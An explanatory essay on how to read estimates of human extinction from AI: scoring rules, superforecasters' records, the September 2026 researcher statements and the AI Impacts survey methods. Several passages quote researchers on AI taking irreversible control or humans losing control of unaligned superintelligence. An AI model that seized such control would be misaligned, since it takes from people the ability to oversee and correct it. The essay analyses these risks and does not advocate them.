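# Estimating the probability of human extinction from AI, and how far to trust the estimates

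## What these estimates are and how forecasts are scored

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being, either because people lose control of it or because someone uses it to build weapons. Nobody knows whether this will happen, so people often give it a probability, informally called p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The estimates he collects span almost the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

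Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, told CNN in August 2026 that he put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A month later, after Anthropic staff had published similar warnings, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, was "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0% (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*). He said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026).

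Hinton gave a probability of 10% to 20% that AI will kill everyone and at least 80% that humanity will survive to 2050, so neither outcome would prove him wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, which makes Huang's figure easier to test than Hinton's.

### Degree of belief and long-run frequency

Many familiar probabilities come from counting cases or from the rules of a game. *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;*, an article in HuffPost's Greek edition, gives an example of each. Under the rules of the British National Lottery, a ticket wins some prize about once in 4.9 tries, or 20.4% of the time. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year out of some eight billion, so the annual risk per person is very roughly 0.01%. Both probabilities are long-run frequencies, meaning the share of similar cases in which the event occurs. Human extinction can happen at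 most once, so a 10% probability of it cannot mean that humanity dies out in one of every ten arrivals of advanced AI.

A probability can mean a degree of belief, or how strongly a particular person expects an event given what that person knows. Betting gives the idea a working definition. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% regards ten cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, an interviewer asked Hinton how he would bet between those who expect people to stay in control of AI and those, like the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are sure it would wipe everyone out. Hinton replied that the truth lay somewhere between them and that he did not know where. He said he often gives 10% to 20%, but "that's just gut".

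Degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of a forecaster who rates a war in the next three years as less likely than a war in any single one of them. Anyone who gives extinction by 2100 a lower probability than extinction by 2050 makes the same mistake. Such checks catch inconsistent estimates, but an estimate of 0.1% and one of 60% can both pass them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, any sensible reader would ask for the evidence, because stating a probability does not justify it.

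### Calibration and resolution

With enough outcomes, we can check a forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance happen, about a fifth of those given 20%, and so on. Human extinction has no frequency to compare with a forecast, but we can measure how well calibrated a forecaster has been on other subjects.

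Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. On the other 150 days, this forecaster gives a 10% chance, and it rains on 15. The second set of forecasts is also perfectly calibrated, but it separates the days when rain is likely from the days when it is unlikely. Researchers call this ability resolution.

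Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, measured both abilities with a standard formula that splits a forecaster's average squared error:

average squared error = calibration error − resolution + variability

To work it out, sort the N forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Group k holds nₖ forecasts of fₖ, and the event happened in a share oₖ of them; o is the share across all N forecasts. The parts are then:

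- calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²
- variability = o(1 − o)

Variability depends only on the events, and for the rain it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The first forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so their error is also 0.21. The rival's resolution of 0.12 reduces their error to 0.09. For events that happen 1% of the time, variability is only 0.0099, so a forecaster who always says "1%" gets an almost perfect score. Distinguishing that forecaster from a skilled one takes a very large number of forecasts.

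### The Brier score and the log score

Two rules are in common use for turning a forecast and its result into a grade. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result over every possible outcome. With f as the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, Karger and colleagues write it for a yes-or-no question as

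Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

Zero is the best score and 2 the worst, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.5. (Many publications drop the factor of 2, as the formula for squared error above does. Anyone comparing two Brier scores should first check that they are on the same scale.) The log score is the natural logarithm of the same quantity:

log score = ln(f)

The best log score is also zero, but the score falls without limit as f approaches zero. A forecast of 1% gives f = 0.01 if the event happens and f = 0.99 if it does not.

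| Forecast | Result | f | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | happens | 0.01 | 1.9602 | −4.605 |
| 1% | does not happen | 0.99 | 0.0002 | −0.010 |
| 10% | happens | 0.10 | 1.6200 | −2.303 |
| 10% | does not happen | 0.90 | 0.0200 | −0.105 |

If nothing happens, the person who said 10% does slightly worse than the person who said 1%, by 0.02 on the Brier score and 0.095 on the log score. If the event happens, the person who said 1% does worse, by 0.34 and 2.3. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1% of an event that then happens, the Brier scores differ by less than 0.04, but the log scores again differ by 2.3, because each tenfold cut in the probability adds the same penalty. Karger and colleagues recommend log scoring for existential risks for this reason. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets the maximum Brier score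 of 2 and can still recover on later questions, but the log score penalty is infinite.

Both rules are "strictly proper". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule this way when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold, and only by doing so. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of

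2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the reported probability q, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected log score, p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest only when q = p. So a researcher who believes 10% but says 1% to avoid sounding alarmist raises the expected Brier score from 0.18 to 0.196, and worsens the expected log score from −0.325 to −0.470. Exaggerating also worsens the score: believing 1% and saying 10% raises the expected Brier score from 0.020 to 0.036. Other rules that look just as reasonable can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the score were the unsquared gap between forecast and result, for example, anyone who believed 10% would do best to report zero.

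In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts. On that approach, a person's degree of belief is roughly the number they report when such a rule decides their reward.

Scoring influences only people who expect a score and care about it, and most published estimates of AI risk come from people who do neither. Hinton told The Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that the aim of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, as reported in Infobae's *El 'padrino de la IA' advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds attention and reputation as motives, and cites Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who prospered by advertising the predictions that had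 come true. Some scholars would even have the scoring penalize underestimates more heavily, because they consider underestimating an extinction risk far worse than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues object that this would corrupt the forecasts. They would have forecasters report what they believe and leave it to policymakers to weigh one kind of error more heavily than the other. That seems right, because a reader cannot use an estimate without knowing how much the forecaster has added for safety.

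### Superforecasters and their record

The political scientist and psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,000 predictions from 284 pundits between 1983 and 2003, according to Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). He found that experts often made forecasts too vague to score. For example, a warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis doesn't specify what counts as a crisis or how soon it must happen. Harford summarizes Tetlock's remedy as tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting.

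In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament on those lines between five university-based groups. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree. The project started its first year with 2,246 of them and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork. At the end of that year the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters.

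Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in their second year, as would be expected if their first-year results had been luck. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, they averaged a Brier score of 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.07 for those made in the last. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26. The first-week gap is more impressive, since by the last week events have often partly settled the answer. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the high accuracy lasted for two years, over hundreds of questions.

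The superforecasters' accuracy was partly due to effort. They made 7.8 predictions per question on average, while the typical participant made fewer than two. Teamwork may also have helped. The researchers put all 60 superforecasters into elite teams, so the second-year scores cannot show how well the same people would have done alone. The group's record is still real, but it is weaker evidence for the accuracy of a single estimate from one superforecaster working alone.

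The record also comes from short-range questions about world politics. The tournament's first two years covered 199 of them, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Even at that range, a careful forecast could go badly wrong. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered the figure as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had arguably reasoned better than untrained people working alone, but they averaged a worse Brier score on the question, 1.44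 compared with 1.31.

Mellers and colleagues describe their forecasters' calibration as remarkably good overall, though leaning towards overconfidence. They checked it in steps of about five percentage points, which is too coarse to tell a well-judged 1% from a well-judged 0.1%. Tetlock, Karger and colleagues grant that nobody yet knows how fast accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. They expect the most useful forecasters of existential risk to be those who keep updating their views of the near future, rather than those who claim to see decades ahead.

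Extinction is also harder to forecast than the questions on which superforecasters built their reputation, for three reasons. First, there are no past cases to count. As Hinton told the BBC, humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than itself. Second, the probability may well be low, in the range where people's estimates are least stable. Third, no one would be left to score a correct prediction, so, as Harford observes, setting a deadline and waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test one.

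## Fixing the outcome, the date and the conditions

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts soon drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Colleagues and former colleagues joined in, some giving probabilities, and news outlets compared the figures. Four of these figures mostly concern different claims, although International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) described them as "different numbers on the same claim". Before comparing two forecasts, a reader has to know what would count as the event, by when it must happen, and what the forecaster assumes people will do in the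 meantime.

### The statements of September 2026

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied to Coxon, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This gives only a lower bound, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but their deadlines differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Coxon also gave no probability, only the word "could".

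Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". This is a weaker claim than it looks in a headline, because a person can say the same of several numbers at once.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a higher estimate, a chance of about 50% that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He sets no date for the deaths, but expects human actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. He also says the figure is not precise. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, drawing on the British Express, reports that Irving had earlier settled on "10–90%", felt unable to narrow it, and decided that the honest thing to do was take the middle.

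The highest figure came from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. According to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, he put the risk of human extinction over the next three years at 70% if there is no regulation or slowdown, but added that both are still quite possible. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10%, without a date, in a video described in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*.

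| Person | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | everyone dies | end of the decade | none given | "could" |
| Hubinger | all humans die | ten years | none given | more than 10% |
| Hinton | all humans die | ten years | none given | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Nanda | human extinction | none given | none given | at least 10% |
| Irving | everyone dies | none for the deaths | none given | about 50% |
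| Williams | human extinction | three years | no regulation or slowdown | 70% |
| Christiano | irreversible loss of control | "the very near term" | none given | "meaningful risk" |

Of the people in the table who gave a number, only Hubinger and Hinton were answering the same question.

### Extinction, loss of control and catastrophe

The last row of the table is about a different outcome, loss of control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Ghaffary 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). The news site Semafor carried the same statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026). Christiano distinguished loss of control from extinction. In a passage quoted by Axios, he expects people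 to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and adds, "If that happens then most people could die."

Extinction means that everyone dies. If 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people died, 83 million would remain. People might also survive but lose control of their future for good, which is called permanent disempowerment. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects that some people survive. Its probability is at least as high as that of extinction and could be much higher. A forecaster's figure for existential catastrophe therefore gives only an upper limit on that forecaster's figure for extinction.

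Some estimates are for outcomes vaguer than extinction. Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", and two people could look at the same world in 2040 and disagree about whether that had happened. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he does not know his probability of literal extinction, although he sees many ways for AI to go badly for humanity. A single p(doom) from him would mix extinction with other bad outcomes.

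Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that by extinction he means "the last human drawing the last breath". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a slightly looser definition that counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. In the CNN report, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A strict definition and a deadline partly meet this objection by specifying what would have to happen and by when.

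The choice of outcome also affects any calculation that uses the probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers restricts the subject to extinction caused by AI and argues that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. If it means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the figure falls to 830,000. If the outcome were instead a loss of control that everyone survived, preventing it would save no lives, though it could have other benefits.

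### Converting between deadlines

Forecasts with different deadlines need a common scale. The usual method assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the probability over t years is p, the probability over T years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

If the risk is p in every period of t years, humanity's chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^(T/t), because it has to survive T/t periods in a row. There are 7.4 decades between 2026 and 2100, so at a risk of 10% a decade, the chance of surviving to 2100 is 0.9^7.4, or about 46%, and the risk by 2100 is about 54%.

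The same formula can convert a risk over a long period to one over a shorter period. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which was then 78 years off. At a constant rate, that is about 0.05% a decade. The published figures of 10% and 0.38% differ by a factor of about 26, but the risks per decade differ by a factor of about 200. If Coxon's decade ends with 2030, a risk of 10% over ten years is equivalent to about 4% by then.

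But a constant risk may be a poor assumption for AI, and the people quoted above don't appear to hold it. Hubinger considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low, International Business Times reports. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that view, the yearly risk stays near zero until such a system exists and then jumps. Irving expects the decisive period to end within about ten years. If it ends well, the risk afterwards should be much smaller, and applying the earlier yearly rate through 2100 would overstate the total. By contrast, the XPT superforecasters placed most of the danger in the second half of the century. Their median for 2050 was 0.03%, whereas a constant rate would have given 0.14%.

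Uncertainty about the risk per decade also affects the estimate for 2100. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI poses no risk and that it poses a 20% risk in every decade. The risk over the first decade is 10%, as before. By 2100 it is 40%, which is lower than a constant 10% risk per decade would give, because each decade that humanity survives makes the safe case more likely. If all the risk fell in the first decade, the figure for 2100 would still be 10%.

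Hubinger's probability of 10% by 2036 implies at least 10% by 2100, because the longer period includes the shorter one. For the same reason, the median superforecaster's 0.38% by 2100, given in 2022, implies at most 0.38% by 2036. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least 26 times the superforecaster's for either date, however the risk is spread over time. Converting the dates cannot reconcile the two forecasts, though they were made four years apart and some of the superforecasters may have changed their minds since.

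Even an exact deadline can apply either to the deaths or to the point after which they can't be prevented. Soares told CNN that humanity could "silently cross the point of no return" well before anyone died. Suppose AI took irreversible control in 2034 and the last people died in 2045. A forecast of extinction by 2036 would be counted as wrong, even though extinction had been certain since 2034. Irving's two to ten years refer to the period in which the outcome is decided, not to when people would die.

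### What a forecast assumes people will do

Williams's 70% is a conditional forecast: it gives the probability of extinction supposing that one particular thing happens, and says nothing about how likely that thing is. An unconditional forecast takes every possible course of events into account, each weighted by its probability:

P(extinction) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(extinction in that scenario)

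Williams puts the risk at 70% in a world without regulation or a slowdown. If the risk in a world with either one were 5%, a figure invented here for illustration, the overall risk would depend heavily on how likely each world is.

| Chance of no regulation or slowdown (invented) | Calculation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 5% | 37.5% |
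| 10% | 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 5% | 11.5% |

Someone who agreed with Williams about the danger if nothing changes could still publish an overall figure of 11.5% because they expected governments or companies to act, and newspapers would report the two as opponents.

Soares has given both a conditional and an unconditional forecast. The title of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast close to 100%. Asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, he gave a lower figure, "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. The two are consistent if Soares is unsure whether anyone will build superintelligence within the decade. A critic can then dispute the second figure without disputing the first. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make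 mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI has not shown that it can keep improving itself without people. His doubt is about whether superintelligence will be built. A reader who shared it could accept Christiano's warning about unaligned superintelligence in full and still put the risk for the next decade near zero.

Speakers often leave it unclear which kind of forecast they are making. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three, and then said, "It depends on what we do next" (NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*). He also told the audience he was describing what happens "if we keep creating AI the way we are doing". His overall figure is presumably lower if the one in three applies only to that course, but if it already allows for a change of course, his figure for continuing as now must be higher.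 Surveys can remove the ambiguity by stating the condition, as AI Impacts did when it asked researchers to suppose that human-level machine intelligence would be built.

The distinction matters most when someone uses a low number to argue against precautions. In the last row of the table, the overall risk is 11.5% only because the forecaster puts a 90% probability on protective action. If a government judged that risk tolerable, did nothing and persuaded everyone else to do nothing, the risk would be 70%. Similarly, a forecast of few deaths from a flood may depend on the town evacuating, in which case it would be a bad reason to stay at home. A government needs two conditional forecasts, one for acting and one for not acting.

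Even a pair of estimates, one with a policy and one without, can mislead, because the circumstances that lead governments to adopt the policy may also affect the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control. A treaty would halve the risk in either case, from 40% to 20% if AI is hard to control and from 2% to 1% if it is easy. But governments have an 80% chance of signing it in the hard case, where the danger is obvious, and only a 20% chance in the easy case. A well-calibrated forecaster would then give a 16% risk of extinction with a treaty and about 10% without one. The treaty looks harmful, although it halves the risk in both cases. Estimating a policy's effect requires comparing the risk with and without it in the same circumstances, and few published figures are based on that comparison.

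### Percentages, odds and other people's votes

Even when the outcome, date and conditions are fixed, the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. As part of its work on the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this on members of the public with two versions of a question about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 30 million when they gave odds, in the form "1 in so many", and saw examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

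The first figure is 1.5 million times the second. That gap is far larger than the one between Hubinger and the superforecasters on any of the conversions above, and only the form of the question changed. A likely reason is that people asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, so "very unlikely" becomes 1% or 5%. Odds make it easier to express much smaller chances, and the examples may also have pulled answers down. Because the odds version both changed the format and added examples, their effects cannot be separated. It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe, and many probably had no settled belief to measure. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and may answer more consistently, but a figure for what the public thinks about extinction means little without the exact wording of the question.

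The same institute later misreported the answers to one of its own questions. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these predicted shares of panelists as probabilities, giving a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

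In November 2025 a reader commenting on the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out two problems. The first was that the plain wording claimed too much, because reality can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without matching it. The institute agreed to correct that. The second, more fundamental problem was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

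Suppose one panelist is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. If both report the share they expect on average, both answer 23%, even though the first is sure the rapid scenario will lose the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance of winning. The published average therefore doesn't show how likely the panelists think the rapid scenario is to win.

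The pseudonymous blogger titotal raised the second problem with the institute, which changed the wording in both its report and its announcement. The institute now describes the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario. titotal later published a full account of the error.

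## Surveying AI researchers

The figures that made headlines in September 2026 came from people who chose to speak up. Most AI researchers did not, but a survey can reach some of them. The longest-running one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

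The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the mean was 18.3%. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that three wordings of the question together received 1,489 answers. Of these answers, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%.

### From the invitation to the median

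AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on where they have published. For the 2024 round, it invited those who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After it removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

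The invitation avoids the subject of risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders. Before a round, it watches test respondents take the survey while they say aloud what they think each question means.

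AI Impacts assigns most questions to a randomly chosen group of between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets the survey cover more topics while taking each person 15 minutes. The people in each group should hold much the same views as respondents as a whole, though not necessarily the same views as everyone invited.

Everyone gets two questions that mention extinction. For the first, respondents suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second comes near the end, in one of three versions:

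- the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment;
- the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes that outcome;
- the probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

In 2023 nearly half of the respondents got the first version, and about a quarter got each of the others. AI Impacts reports the median, the mean (which a minority of very high answers pulls up) and the share of respondents whose answers were above certain levels.

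The headline figure of 10% comes from the first version, which has no deadline and covers more than extinction, so it is only an upper limit for extinction. Grace acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of that probability is for literal extinction. But Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind.

### Earlier rounds and a puzzle about loss of control

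The medians from the first three rounds hardly moved.

| Round | Respondents | "Extremely bad" outcome | Extinction or disempowerment, any AI cause | Same, through loss of control | Same as any AI cause, within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not asked |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for the five outcomes were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. They add up to only 80% because AI Impacts took the median of each outcome separately. The 5% for an extremely bad outcome came back in 2022, although another team's survey had found 2% on a similar question, as AI Impacts noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

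The fifth column of the table shouldn't be higher than the fourth. Loss of control is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity. People could also do it deliberately, for example with AI-designed weapons. Anyone who gives a 10% probability to this outcome through loss of control must therefore give at least 10% to it from any AI cause. No respondent broke this rule, because each saw only one version of the question. But random assignment should have produced groups with similar views, and the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median.

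Chance might explain this in 2022, when AI Impacts split 738 people among the versions, but it is less convincing for 2023, when the same thing happened with nearly four times as many respondents. More likely, "future AI advances" is vague, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how the disaster would happen and makes it easier to imagine. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a detailed story more probable than a broader event that includes it.

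So a few extra words doubled the median when they should have lowered it or left it unchanged. Many respondents probably had no settled probability in mind before they read the question, and formed one from the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also found that answers varied with the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which question they were asked. Each question went to over 600 people, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points between groups of that size. Estimates of dates are even more sensitive to wording than estimates of risk. The 2024 respondents' median date for AI that outperforms people at everything differed by 56 years depending on how AI Impacts asked.

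The difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% therefore means little. This applies to the rise between 2023 and 2024 too, even though AI Impacts kept the wording the same. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median moves in jumps. Suppose 51 out of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10%. The median is 5%. If two researchers switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In the actual survey, the mean on the general question rose modestly, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median only just reached 10%, since 51% of the pooled answers in 2024 were 10% or higher.

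Individual answers vary much more than any of these shifts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Grace concludes that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though she adds that the group's combined answer could still be good.

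### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently from those who did. If so, the published figures are too high.

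Grace first replies that such response rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That is a fair defence of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

Her other replies are more relevant. The invitation doesn't mention risk, so most people could not have declined because of it. Only about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey and looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction does not come up until the third page. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. Few respondents came from the AI safety community, where people follow the survey and are keen to take it. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought about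 the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

This evidence makes it unlikely that worried enthusiasts produced the result, but it doesn't show what the people who never opened the email think. The 2024 survey establishes only that about 760 researchers, equal to less than 4% of the addresses on the list, gave a probability of at least 10%.

If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as those who would answer less, the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 34% of everyone invited, and the median would drop below 10%. For the share to be only one in ten, the more worried group would have to be over nine times as likely to reply. That large a difference seems implausible when the invitation doesn't mention risk, though a factor of two seems possible.

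Some of the response bias may instead have lowered the estimates. AI Impacts looked up details of many people who did not reply to its 2023 survey and compared them with those who did. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for that would raise the overall figure. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so correcting for their lower response rate would change little.

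### Leading questions and quick answers

The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that AI Impacts promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat by asking for the probability that it causes extinction. This, too, would push the answers up. Grace points out that four differently worded questions all gave medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, and that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they were asked about extinction.

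Her first point doesn't fully answer the objection, because all four questions mention extinction. They can show whether one phrase matters more than another, but not whether researchers would raise the subject unprompted. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that left the subject open, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. AI Impacts found something similar in 2024, when 83% of respondents considered AI-assisted misinformation a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But a reader who knows only the 10% figure would probably think AI researchers are more frightened than these answers suggest.

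People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test on the public, described above, the median was 5% when people gave percentages and far below one in a million when they gave odds. Grace doubts that this affects AI researchers much. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% and who wanted a whole number would say 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would say 5%. She also notes that many researchers gave much higher answers, which can hardly all be tiny estimates reported wrongly, and that the effect has appeared only once.

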